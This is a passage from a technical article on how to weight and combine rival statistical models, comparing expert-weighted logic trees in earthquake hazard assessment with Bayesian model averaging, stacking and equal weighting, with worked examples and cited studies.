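A sceptic who began with a weight of 0.1 on the better-performing model would raise it to 0.69 with the original data and to 0.98 with twice as much data.

A very small difference in fit can produce these odds. If the original dataset had 100 observations, a difference of 3 means that one model gave each outcome a probability about 3% higher, on average, than the other, which few people would notice on a graph.

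Large datasets make the odds between models extreme. Treating the 32,349 recordings behind the New Zealand hazard model as independent would turn an average advantage of 0.001 in log score per recording into odds of about 100 trillion to 1. That would overstate the evidence, because many recordings come from the same earthquake. Even a calculation that accounted for this dependence would mostly reward models for predicting smaller or more distant earthquakes, since those supply nearly all the recordings.

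### Vague priors on the parameters

Giving a parameter a very wide prior has little effect on the fitted curve, but it can change the model's weight a great deal. Analysts who know little about a parameter often choose such a prior because they think it is cautious.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, give a formula that makes the effect easy to see. They use a common prior for linear regression, in which the prior standard deviation of a coefficient is √g times the standard error of its estimate. If the noise level is known and the same for all the models, the marginal likelihood of a model with pₖ coefficients is proportional to

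(1 + g)^(−pₖ/2) × exp(−Rₖ/2)

where Rₖ measures how far the fitted model misses the data. Increasing g barely changes Rₖ once g is large, but it keeps shrinking the first factor, and shrinks it more for models with more coefficients.

Suppose one model has one more coefficient than its rival, and its log marginal likelihood is 3 higher when g = 100. Widening the prior has the following effect.

| Prior standard deviation, in standard errors | Fitted coefficients, relative to least squares | Weight on the larger model |
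|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.999999 | 0.18 |

The fitted coefficients change by about 1%, but the larger model goes from having much more weight than the smaller one to having less. In all three rows, the least-squares estimate of the extra coefficient is 3.3 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would count as clear evidence that the coefficient belongs in the model.

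More data may not remove the influence of the prior. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, compare two models of a fair coin, both of which include the true chance of heads. One allows a chance between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other allows any chance between 0 and 1. As the tosses accumulate, the narrower model's weight settles at 5/6, because its prior is five times as dense around one half. If its range were 0.49 to 0.51, the weight would settle at 50/51.

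Yang and Zhu think 5/6 is more reasonable than one half here, since the narrower model is more informative. That is a fair defence if the ranges express real knowledge, but if an analyst chose them for convenience, the weights partly reflect that choice. *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* lists this sensitivity to the ranges among the disadvantages of Bayesian model probabilities, and proposes weights based on comparing each model with a flexible reference model.

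### Selecting one model instead of combining several

If one model predicts even slightly better than the others on average, its lead in log marginal likelihood grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, so its weight approaches one. A forecaster should want this if that model is true. But if all the models are false and a blend of them would predict better, BMA moves away from the blend as data accumulate.

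The computer scientist Pedro Domingos compared several ways of combining models on benchmark data, found that BMA did worst and suggested that it might be flawed. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that the only flaw was the belief that BMA is a method for combining models. He calls BMA "soft model selection". It assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and it spreads weight across several hypotheses only while there are too few data to identify that one.

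Minka's example has three overlapping circles on a plane. A point's correct label is "o" if it lies inside at least two circles, and "x" otherwise. Each of the three hypotheses uses only one circle, but their majority vote labels every point correctly. BMA starts near this vote, but the circles are not quite symmetrically placed, so one hypothesis makes slightly fewer errors than the others. As the training data grow, BMA shifts its weight to that hypothesis, and its accuracy on new points falls. Minka notes that the same would eventually happen if the error rates were 20% and 19.99%.

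In a hazard forecast, this concentration removes the variance between models. Suppose the two models for the town had equal prior weights, and a long record of small earthquakes then favoured the low-rate model by 400 to 1. The high-rate model would add almost nothing to the forecast of damaging shaking, even if the small earthquakes were poor evidence about large ones.

### Confidence when every model is wrong

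BMA can also become nearly certain of a model that has no real advantage. Yang and Zhu show this with a fair coin and two models that are wrong by the same amount, one with a 40% chance of heads and the other with 60%. If x of n tosses are heads, the odds in favour of the 60% model are

(0.6/0.4)^(2x − n)

With 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the 60% model gets a weight of 0.992. With 494 heads, the 40% model gets that weight. Both models stay below 0.99 only if the number of heads is within five of half the tosses. The chance of this is 27% for 1,000 tosses, 9% for 10,000 and 0.9% for a million. More tosses make false certainty more likely because the gap between heads and tails typically grows with the square root of the number of tosses, and each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% model by 1.5.

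Equal weights would have given the correct forecast of 50% throughout. After 506 heads, BMA gives almost a 60% chance of heads on the next toss, which worsens the expected log score by about 0.02 per toss.

Two models rarely have exactly equal errors, but nearly equal errors also cause trouble. Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% model with a 42% model, which is closer to the truth. With enough tosses, BMA would choose the 42% model, but after 1,000 tosses it still gives the 60% model a weight above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of such a mistake stays above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. If both models err in the same direction, as with 40% and 42%, the problem does not arise, and BMA correctly favours the 42% model.

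Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian analyses of evolutionary trees can produce extreme probabilities. The first such analysis gave one tree for five species of great apes a probability of 0.9999, based on only 739 sites in their genes. Biologists have since found that the same data can support conflicting trees with near certainty if they change the assumed model of how genes evolve.

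Oelrich and colleagues found similar behaviour in two well-known applications. The first compared nine versions of a widely used model of the US economy, and one version had a probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times, keeping blocks of neighbouring observations together, and recalculated the probabilities each time. Only 35% of the resampled datasets gave any version a probability above 0.99, and five different versions exceeded that level in at least one dataset. The second was a brain-imaging study in which the original analysis gave certainty about which region receives the signal when people listen to speech. Resampling the study's 25 subjects sometimes gave near certainty about a different region.

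Their mathematical results help to show when high confidence in one model is justified. Suppose two regression models have the same number of coefficients and the correct noise level. Let D be the expected lead in total log score that either model would have over the other if it were true. Leaving aside a term for differences in flexibility, the log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of about √(2D), which is 10 when D is 50. With that D, if one of the models is true, the log Bayes factor averages about 50 in its favour, and BMA practically always gives it nearly all the weight. If both are equally wrong, the average is zero but the standard deviation is still 10, so in about two thirds of datasets one model or the other will get a weight above 0.99 by luck.

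The Bayes factor varies most when the models' best predictions are far apart, when the models are flexible in different ways, and when they assume less noise than there is. This is a problem for hazard assessment, where analysts often choose contrasting models on purpose to cover the range of defensible views. Draper advised statisticians to do something similar. Oelrich and colleagues agree that this approach works if analysts can fill the space between the extremes with many others, but warn that a short list of very different models is likely to produce overconfident weights.

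The penalty for flexibility can also fail. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, applied models that assume constant noise to data whose noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted to progressively worse models with progressively more parameters.

### Bayesian replies

A defender of BMA can answer that the result follows from the analyst's assumptions. If a coin must have either a 40% or a 60% chance of heads, then 506 heads in 1,000 tosses is strong evidence for 60%. The analyst's mistake was to give every other value a probability of zero.

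The simplest fix is to add more models to the list. Getting 506 heads is about 64 million times as probable under a fair coin as under the 60% model, so an analyst who had given the fair coin a prior weight of just 1% would now give it almost all the weight. But someone has to think of the missing model, and in earthquake hazard it may be one that nobody has developed yet.

Another fix is to replace the list of rival models with one larger model that includes them as special cases. For the coin, the chance of heads becomes a parameter that can take any value from 0 to 1. After 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, the posterior is centred near 0.506, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. Oelrich and colleagues' results support this approach, because each version of the larger model has other versions very similar to it.

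*Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2017) shows that model weights can be misleading even when there is plenty of data. In its example, a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and one model allows any bias towards heads while the other allows any bias towards tails. The weight on the heads model never settles, however many times the coin is tossed. In very large datasets it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.9 in a tenth of them. Yet the posterior for the chance of heads, calculated from the same priors and data, concentrates around one half. An analyst who looked only at the model weights could conclude that the coin is biased, without seeing that any bias is tiny.

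Minka suggests applying Bayes' theorem to combinations of models, which assumes that some blend of the hypotheses generated the data. In the example with circles, the weights then converge on the equal vote. A related method is confusingly named "ensemble Bayesian model averaging". *Uncertainty Quantification of Mass Models Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging* (Saito, Dillmann and colleagues, 2024) uses it to combine six models of atomic nuclei. BMA calculates the probability of the whole dataset under each model and then averages over the models. The ensemble method averages over the models separately for each observation and then multiplies the results, so different models can account for different observations. With 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, the best-fitting ensemble weights are 0.47 for the 40% model and 0.53 for the 60% model, which give a 50.6% chance of heads. These fitted mixture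 weights do not have to approach zero or one as data accumulate.

*Robust and Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins, 2020) keeps the original list of models but averages their posterior weights over many resampled datasets. For the coin with 506 heads, this would lower the 60% model's weight from 0.992 to about 0.65. Stacking chooses weights to make the combined forecast as accurate as possible, without assuming that one of the models is true. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) extends this method to whole probability forecasts.

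There is no agreed rule for choosing between a list of models and a larger model. According to a blog post about Oelrich and colleagues' paper, *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), one can embed separate models in a continuous family or cut a continuous family into separate models. Statisticians are usually content with ordinary Bayesian updating for continuous parameters but uneasy about it for separate models, and according to the post, a theory that covers both is needed. A larger model also needs priors for its extra parameters and can still be wrong.

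### Calculated weights in earthquake hazard

Seismologists have tried several ways to replace or update expert weights. Bodda, Keller and colleagues (2021) applied BMA to ground-motion models. They object that analysts usually weight these models by expert judgment, with no comprehensive method for setting the weights under uncertainty, and that overcautious hazard estimates make nuclear plants expensive to build or upgrade. Their method treats the ground-motion models as Bayesian linear models, whose marginal likelihoods have exact formulas, so calculating the weights takes little computation. They tested the resulting mixture against the European Strong-Motion database. The exact formulas avoid approximation error, but the weights can still depend on the priors for the models' coefficients.

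Data are much scarcer for source models. *Objective Quantification of the Seismic Source Model for Nuclear Sites* (Mosca, Baptie and colleagues, 2019) studied Wylfa Newydd, a proposed nuclear site in Wales. British nuclear plants must withstand shaking with an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, but the usable catalogue had only 219 earthquakes within 300 kilometres of the site, some as small as magnitude 2.1. Mosca and colleagues began with 13 maps that divide the region into zones, with earthquakes equally likely everywhere within a zone.

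They simulated six million earthquake catalogues from these maps, drawing the earthquake rates, the largest possible magnitude and other parameters at random from set ranges. Only 217,603 catalogues matched the region's overall earthquake rate and its balance of small and large earthquakes. They then compared the number and average magnitude of earthquakes in small grid squares between the simulated and real catalogues, and converted the fit into posterior probabilities.

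Six maps remained, with weights between 0.14 and 0.18. The engineers who had assessed the site for its developer used five maps, only two of which were among the six. They had given the other three a combined weight of 0.55. Mosca and colleagues explain that their method favours maps based on past earthquakes over maps based on tectonics because it evaluates every map against the earthquake catalogue. The two sets of weights still produced almost the same hazard curve.

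This agreement shows that the hazard at Wylfa is not very sensitive to the choice between these sets of maps, but not that either set of weights is right. Mosca and colleagues conclude that a short catalogue with no earthquakes above magnitude 6 is not enough to single out one source model. The nearly equal weights may also be partly due to the method, which averages misfit over the grid squares, so evidence does not add up from square to square as it would in a full marginal likelihood. The researchers also acknowledge that the parameter ranges they chose can strongly influence the result, although the paper's title calls the method objective.

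Douglas's *Capturing geographically-varying uncertainty in earthquake ground motion models* combines expert weights with updating. He wanted a logic tree for Europe and the Middle East that would show more uncertainty in countries with few recordings than in countries with many. He built a family of 27 ground-motion models from one existing European model by varying three things, instead of collecting published models.

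- How quickly shaking fades with distance has three versions, based on data from Italy, Turkey and elsewhere, with weights of one third each.
- The average strength of shaking in a country has three levels. For peak acceleration, these are 0.6, 1.2 and 2.5 times the original model, with weights of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185.
- Statistical error in the original model accounts for the remaining three branches.

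Douglas based the three levels of shaking on differences between well-recorded regions, including Italy, Turkey, Greece and Iran. A country with no recordings keeps the default weights. Where local recordings exist, he updates the weights on the nine combinations of fading and strength using each model's log-likelihood, a measure of how well it predicts the recordings, but leaves the branches for statistical error unchanged.

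Douglas tried this for Georgia, Iran and Italy. The recordings were most informative about how shaking fades with distance, so uncertainty fell mainly at moderate and long distances. Close to an earthquake it hardly changed, even in Italy, which has many recordings. There the standard deviation of the models' predictions, in natural logarithms, fell from about 0.45 to 0.41, which reduced an error of one standard deviation from a factor of 1.57 to 1.51. Douglas attributes the small change to the large uncertainty that remains about a country's average level of shaking, even with many recordings. The updating method may also contribute, because in its usual form it scores each model by its average log-likelihood per recording, so a thousand recordings count for no more than ten with the same average fit.

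An earlier version of the scheme dealt with earthquakes caused by industrial projects, where engineers cannot know the local shaking in advance but can start recording it as soon as work begins. Douglas and his colleagues built 36 models to cover the plausible range. A later study found that updating their weights worked in practice at a geothermal site in Australia's Cooper Basin, whose data had not been used to build the models. Such projects suit updating because they produce many small earthquakes before a damaging one is likely. A town waiting for its first large earthquake in centuries may have to rely on the default weights for a long time.

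## Weights chosen for predictive accuracy, and equal weights

Expert weights and BMA weights both express how much someone should believe each model. A forecaster can instead choose the weights that make the combined forecast most accurate. A weight of 0.4 then means that the combined forecast is most accurate when this model contributes 40% of it, not that the model has a 40% chance of being true.

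### How stacking sets the weights

Stacking began in the 1990s as a way to average point forecasts, which each give a single best guess. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, by Yao, Vehtari, Simpson and Gelman, sets out a version for whole distributions, which has the following steps.

1. Leave out one observation, fit every model to the rest, and record the probability that each fitted model gives to the missing observation.
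2. Do the same for every other observation. The result is a table with a row for each observation and a column for each model.
3. Find the weights, none negative and adding up to one, that maximise the total log score of the mixture on the held-out observations.
4. Fit the models to all the data and mix their forecasts with these weights.

The quantity to maximise in step 3 is

Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

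where y₋ᵢ stands for all the data except observation i.

BMA scores each model by how well it alone accounts for the whole dataset. Stacking averages over the models at each observation, as the ensemble method for atomic nuclei does, so a model can receive weight for predicting well the observations that the other models predict badly, even if its total score is lower than theirs.

BMA and stacking also score different forecasts. The marginal likelihood used in BMA includes a model's earliest forecasts, which depend almost entirely on its prior. Stacking scores a model's forecast of each observation after the model has been fitted to all the others, so a vague prior has little influence. In the earlier regression example, where widening the prior reversed the BMA weights, the stacking weights would hardly have changed.

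In an example from Yao and colleagues, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models have the same standard deviation but whole-number means from 1 to 8, so none of them is right. The two closest models err in opposite directions, one with a mean of 3, which is 0.4 too low, and the other with a mean of 4, which is 0.6 too high. Under BMA with equal priors, the log odds favouring the first of these over the second grow by 0.1 per observation on average. After 1,000 observations, the model centred on 3 typically has nearly all the weight.

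With plenty of data, stacking gives a weight of about 0.62 to the model centred on 3, 0.38 to the model centred on 4, and nothing to the other six. The blend's expected log score is 0.01 per observation below that of the true distribution, compared with 0.08 for the model that BMA selects. The blend's variance is still too high, at 1.24 instead of 1, but the blend is much closer to the true distribution than any single model is. In repeated simulations, stacking scored better than BMA except in very small samples.

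The researchers then added copies of the model centred on 4. Each copy brings its own prior weight, so under BMA ten copies together get ten times as much weight, relative to the other models, as a single copy would. BMA's forecasts got worse as the researchers added copies, while stacking's stayed the same because a copy doesn't allow any new blends.

Stacking weights can look strange when read as degrees of belief. In another application, Yao and colleagues modelled whether 3,020 households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells would switch to a safe well nearby. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible curve and 0.09 to a simple model that is a special case of that curve. Anyone who believes the simple model must also believe the flexible one, so the extra 0.09 is hard to interpret as a probability. It makes sense as a correction, because the flexible curve has an implausible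 bend at very short distances, a common fault of such curves, and a small amount of the simple model flattens it.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have repeatedly found that fitted weights do worse than a simple average. This is surprising because fitted weights can take any values, including equal ones, so they ought to do at least as well. James Stock and Mark Watson combined forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries and found that the simple average was among the best methods, along with others that adapt little to the data. In 2004 they named this the "forecast combination puzzle", as Qian, Rolling and colleagues recount in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015).

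A small calculation removes much of the mystery. Suppose two forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent, with variances of 1 and 1.2. If the better forecast has weight w, the variance of the combined error is

w² + 1.2(1 − w)²

Equal weights give a variance of 0.550. The best possible weight is 1.2/2.2, or 0.545, and the variance it gives is also 0.545. Knowing the two error variances exactly would therefore reduce the forecast's variance by less than 1%. If the forecaster's weight misses the best value by d, the variance rises by 2.2d². A miss of 0.05 adds 0.0055, which is more than the 0.0045 reduction from replacing equal weights with the best weight.

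Misses of that size are normal. With n past errors for each forecast, the estimated weight typically misses by about 0.5/√n, so the forecaster needs about 120 past errors, or more than a century of annual data, just to match equal weights.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, blamed this sampling error and supported their explanation with simulations and a new look at results from Stock and Watson. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, gave a general theory. The usual derivation of the best weights treats them as fixed numbers, but in practice they are random because they are estimated from data. If the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, it increases the variance of the combination by the weight's own variance times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. In the example, this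 increase is the 2.2d² term. Forecasters usually estimate the weight from the same data as the forecasts, so the combination can also be biased even if neither forecast is.

Rival models often share data and assumptions, so their errors tend to be correlated. Suppose the errors in the example have a correlation of 0.8 and the forecaster has 30 past errors for each forecast. The approximate variances are as follows.

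| How the forecaster sets the weights | Variance with perfect knowledge | Variance with 30 past errors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| Inverse error variances, ignoring the correlation | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Full optimal formula | 0.966 | 0.998 |

The full formula, which accounts for correlations between forecasts, is best in theory but performs worst in practice. When two forecasts are nearly the same, a short record provides little information about how to divide the weight between them, and the formula responds strongly to noise. Smith and Wallis therefore support the common advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights.

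Equal weights do less well when one forecast is much better than the other. If the two forecasts had independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, equal weights would give an error variance of 1.25 and the best weights 0.8, so even a rough estimate of the best weights would be worth having. Equal weights do well when the forecasts are about equally good. Wang and colleagues describe work by Graham Elliott showing that the possible gain over equal weights is often too small to make up for the error added by estimating the weights.

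The same arithmetic applies when experts choose the weights. Suppose an expert correctly sees that the forecast with variance 1 is the better one and gives it a weight of 0.6. The combined forecast then has a variance of 0.552, slightly higher than with equal weights. Experts are unlikely to help by making fine distinctions among models of similar quality. They can help more by identifying a model that is much worse than the rest.

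### Other explanations, and cases where fitted weights win

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that part of the puzzle comes from tests that cannot detect an improvement. They simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous two, and combined two models that each use only one of those values. In one case the best weights were 0.25 and 0.75, yet at every sample size below 1,000, a standard test found the fitted weights significantly better than equal weights less than half the time. Many studies that found no advantage for fitted weights may therefore have had too little data to detect one.

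Frazier and colleagues propose estimating the models' parameters and the weights together, so that each model is fitted for its contribution to the combined forecast. Forecasters usually fit the models first and the weights afterwards. Frazier and colleagues show that joint estimation removes the puzzle in large samples, and they demonstrate it on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. But Yao and colleagues had tried a joint fit of three simple regressions with between 4 and 50 observations, and it forecast worse than stacking while taking about 30 times as long to compute. Joint estimation is also impractical when separate research groups supply the models as finished products, as happens with many ground-motion models.

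Qian and colleagues point out that published comparisons often include only forecasts that have already been screened, which makes them fairly similar in quality and favours the simple average. In their simulations, the average did well when they kept only the best few models and fell behind as they added weaker ones. Researchers may also be less inclined to highlight the simple average when it does badly.

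They also separate two aims that call for different methods. One is to match the best single forecast, which is the most a combination can do when that forecast already uses all the relevant information. The other is to beat every individual forecast with a blend, which is possible when each has information that the others lack. Searching for the best blend introduces more estimation error than searching for the best single forecast. A forecaster who searches for the best blend when one forecast is already sufficient adds that error without any benefit, and may conclude that simple averages are unbeatable.

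Old performance is a poor guide when conditions change over time. Qian and colleagues simulated a series whose rules changed twice and tested three ways of fitting weights. All three did worse than the simple average when they used the whole history. Using only the latest 20 observations removed outdated data but left less data for fitting the weights. Two of the methods then beat the simple average, by 2% and 5%, but the third, a regression that estimates the weights more aggressively, had an average squared error 64% higher than the simple average's.

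Fitted weights can beat fixed rules when there are many observations per weight. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) combines forecasts of intensive care patients' measurements, with separate weights for each kind of measurement. Across five databases, the fitted combination beat the best single model by 8.7% on average, and the best fixed rule beat it by 7.9%. The puzzle does not appear in these data, but most of the improvement came from combining the models rather than from fitting the weights.

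A compromise is to start from equal weights and let the data move them only a little. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) reviews several methods, including one by Francis Diebold and colleagues that drops most forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest towards equality. Diebold's team found that a simple average of a small, well-chosen group did at least as well as more complex schemes. This suggests that when experts assign weights, choosing which models to include may matter more than choosing between 0.25 and 0.3 for one of them.

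### Rare events and distant dates

Stacking needs outcomes to set the weights. In the town with two models of damaging shaking, the record is a century without any such shaking. Any weight on the high-rate model lowers the mixture's score in each of those years, so stacking gives that model no weight. The hazard estimate becomes the low-rate model's 1 in 10,000 a year, although the same record barely changes the BMA weights. A single year of damaging shaking in that century would have given the high-rate model all the weight.

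Yao and colleagues acknowledge that stacking can be unstable in small samples, and suggest putting a prior on the weights to stabilise them when there are many models. A hazard analyst could centre such a prior on the experts' weights. With a strong prior and a century of quiet years, the weights would stay close to the experts' values, but thousands of relevant outcomes would make the weights depend mainly on the data.

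Weights for long forecasts are also harder to tune. Leaving out single observations from the middle of a record tests how well a model fills gaps, not how well it predicts events a decade ahead. An analyst tuning weights for ten-year forecasts needs the outcomes of ten-year forecasts. If a record covers 40 years and the first 20 are used to fit the models, the rest has room for only two such forecasts that don't overlap. The analyst could tune the weights on one-year forecasts, which are plentiful, but would then have to assume that the models' relative accuracy stays the same at longer range.

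Someone has to judge whether success on the available test carries over to the forecast that matters. California's working group made this judgment when it discounted a smoothing method's success with small earthquakes. The scarcity of data is therefore the best argument for expert weights, but it also leaves the experts without feedback on whether their judgments are any good.

### Near-duplicate models

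Equal weights depend on how people divide up the list of models. In the earlier example of independent forecasts with error variances of 1 and 1.2, adding an exact copy of the worse forecast gives it two thirds of the total weight and raises the variance of the combined forecast from 0.550 to 0.644. The copy contains no new information, yet it raises the variance about 20 times as much as optimal weights would have lowered it. Qian and colleagues saw the same effect when they added redundant forecasts in simulations.

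Equal weights are optimal if all the forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of every pair are equally correlated. Near-duplicates break the condition on correlations even when they are as accurate as the other models. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives a more general result for a family of scores that compare whole distributions. If all the forecasts perform equally well on average, the best fixed weights maximise the expected disagreement within the pool. A forecast that differs from the others should then get more weight than each member of a cluster of similar ones.

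Experts should therefore weight families of related models first, then divide each family's weight among its members. The hard part is deciding which models are related, as critics of logic trees have stressed. Stacking can handle exact copies of a model automatically, but only when there are enough outcomes to fit the weights.

### Mixtures that are too wide

A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, its 90% intervals should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of different, calibrated probability forecasts for an event is uncalibrated and not sharp enough, meaning its probabilities are not extreme enough. Suppose an event initially has a 50% chance, and two forecasters with independent evidence each raise it to 80%. Each forecaster's evidence favours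 the event by 4 to 1, so their combined evidence favours it by 16 to 1, which implies a probability of 94%. The average of their forecasts is still 80%.

For quantities, the corresponding problem is the excess width mentioned earlier. For example, an outcome might be the sum of three independent parts, each with mean 0 and variance 1, where one forecaster knows the first part and another knows the second. Each correctly issues a normal forecast with variance 2, centred on the part they know. An equally weighted mixture of the two forecasts has an average variance of 2.5, of which 2 comes from the variance within each forecast and 0.5 from the difference between their means. But the errors of the mixture's mean have a variance of only 1.5, because averaging cancels some of the forecasters' individual errors. As a result, the mixture's 90% intervals contain the outcome 96% of the time.

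Somebody who knew both parts could forecast with a variance of 1, so the mixture also wastes information. Wallis (2011), in *Combining forecasts*, describes a remedy that Clive Granger proposed for point forecasts. It adds up the N individual forecasts and subtracts N − 1 times the public forecast, which uses only what everybody knows. In the example the public forecast is 0, so the best possible forecast is the sum of the two individual forecasts. The method requires knowing what information the forecasters share, which is rarely possible with models as complicated as those in a hazard assessment.

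Forecasters can also correct the mixture afterwards. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the mixture's cumulative probabilities through a curve with two adjustable parameters and can narrow or widen the distribution. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes a version for two forecasts, in which one weight and the curve's two parameters are estimated from past data.

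Because miscalibration can change, Wu and Griffin update the curve after each outcome. They tested this on nine exchange rates and US inflation. Calibration generally improved, but accuracy improved mainly where the original mixture was badly calibrated. They explain this by showing that the expected gain in log score cannot exceed a measure of the original mixture's miscalibration.

These corrections again need a record of past forecasts and outcomes, but a logarithmic pool does not. It takes a weighted geometric average of the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If all the forecasts are normal distributions, the result is a single normal distribution, narrower than the linear mixture. In the town, the same weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would give a hazard of 1 in 5,000 a year, compared with 1 in 2,700 from the linear mixture. The lower figure is hard to defend if the two models are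 rivals and the weights are the chances that each is right.

Whether an expert-weighted mixture is too wide therefore depends on why its models differ. The two forecasters in the example each know part of the truth, and their forecasts can both be calibrated. At most one of the town's two rival models is calibrated, and if one is right and the weights are sound probabilities, the mixture has the correct width. Real models usually differ both because they use different data and because they rest on incompatible theories, and experts who set weights need to consider which reason matters more.

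Experts also need to look at the spread within each model. If a model's developers have already widened its distribution to allow for the chance that its formula is wrong, combining it with rival models can count the same uncertainty twice. Experts can't see this from the weights alone, so they should examine the combined distribution before settling the weights.

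## The case against a single set of weights

Expert judgment, Bayes' theorem, stacking and equal weighting all produce one weight per model and one combined forecast. Some critics of the logic tree deny that its weights are probabilities. Others accept that the weights express belief but object to reducing that belief to a single average. According to OpenQuake's *Logic trees*, part of the manual for a hazard-modelling program, seismologists have argued intensely since 2005 about what the branches and weights mean.

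### Exclusive and exhaustive models

Probabilities have to add up to one only if the possibilities are mutually exclusive (no two can hold together) and collectively exhaustive (one of them must hold). The faces of a die meet both conditions. In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Bommer and Scherbaum (2008) question whether the branches of a logic tree meet them in practice.

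Two ground-motion models fitted to overlapping sets of recordings may differ only in how they treat distant earthquakes, so they are hardly mutually exclusive. No seismologist expects any of the candidate models to be exactly true. If each model has zero probability of being exactly true, those probabilities add up to zero, so they can't be the weights, which add up to one.

Frank Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn, in *Logic Tree Branch Weights and Probabilities* (2011), want analysts to treat weights as probabilities from the start. They warn against grading models for quality and then scaling the grades to add up to one. Suppose an analyst grades 20 models out of five, and the grades run from 3 to 5 with an average of 4. The scaled weights lie between 0.0375 and 0.0625, close to the 0.05 each model would get under equal weighting. Changing a grade then has little effect on the hazard curve, which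 the analyst may mistake for a sign that the result is robust.

Scherbaum and Kuehn define a weight as the degree of belief that a model is "the one that should be used". In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva regard this wording as a pragmatic substitute for "true", since nobody believes that any path through the logic tree is true. They also raise an objection that would apply even if the list of models were complete.

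In one example, Tim has two biased coins, with a 40% and a 30% chance of heads, and Tom has three, with chances of 70%, 70% and 80%. If someone picks a boy at random before every toss, and then one of his coins at random, heads will come up about 54% of the time in the long run. But a hazard assessment is more like one boy repeatedly tossing the same unknown coin. The long-run frequency will then be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not the 54% average.

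This makes no difference to a single bet on heads, but it does affect the chance of two heads in two tosses, which is 29% if the boy and coin are picked again for each toss and 33% if the same unknown coin is used for both. An insurer with many policies exposed to the same uncertain hazard is in the second situation, and would underestimate the chance of repeated losses if it used only the mean.

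### A weight as the chance of being best

Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that the objection depends on treating a weight as the probability that a model is true. He argues that models are never true, but some are better than others. A weight can therefore be the probability that a model is the best of those considered, and exactly one branch must be the best.

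Apart from ties, this makes the possibilities exclusive and exhaustive. It also gives sensible guidance on near-duplicates. At most one of two almost identical models can be the best, so they must share the probability that a model of their kind is the best.

But valid probabilities alone do not justify the average. The calculation also requires the probability of damaging shaking if a given model is the best. The logic tree uses that model's own forecast for this probability, but the best model on a poor list may still be far from the truth.

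Suppose an expert thinks the true annual rate of damaging shaking in the town with two models has a 70% chance of being 1 in 10,000, a 20% chance of being 1 in 1,000 and a 10% chance of being 1 in 300. The high-rate model, which predicts 1 in 1,000, is the better one in the last two cases. Musson's definition therefore gives it a weight of 0.3, and the mixture is 1 in 2,700, as before. Yet the expert's own mean for the hazard is

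0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0033 = 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,700. The weights are right, but the mixture is too low because it leaves out the chance that even the better model is an underestimate.

Musson's reply works if experts who learned which model was best would adopt its forecast unchanged. If they would still adjust it, the branches need to include that adjustment. The US Geological Survey did something similar when it added higher and lower versions of each ground-motion model in California.

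Which model is best also depends on the purpose. A model may be best for moderate shaking but not for strong shaking, in which case one set of weights can't be right for the whole hazard curve.

Another defence is to read the branches as points on a continuous scale. Bommer's *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2012) requires the branches and weights together to represent an underlying continuous distribution. The Geological Survey's weights of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185 suit this reading because, when placed at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution, they reproduce its mean and almost exactly its variance. Nobody has to believe that one of the three values is true. This reading works well for a single quantity, such as the average strength of shaking, but it's harder to say what continuous scale connects two different theories of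 where earthquakes start.

### Models that share their evidence

The formula for a mixture uses each model's forecast and weight, but it doesn't account for whether the models rest on the same evidence. Morgan Page and Jean Carlson raised this problem in *Methodologies for Earthquake Hazard Assessment* (2006), which analyzed an official forecast for the San Francisco Bay region. The forecast gave a 62% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more between 2003 and 2032.

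The US Geological Survey's 2002 working group combined several models of how the chance of an earthquake changes over time. In the Poisson model, the chance is constant and depends only on the long-term rate of each type of rupture. The Empirical model is a variant that adjusts that rate according to how many earthquakes the region has had recently. If the long-term rate is wrong, the error affects both models, and no choice of weights between them will remove it.

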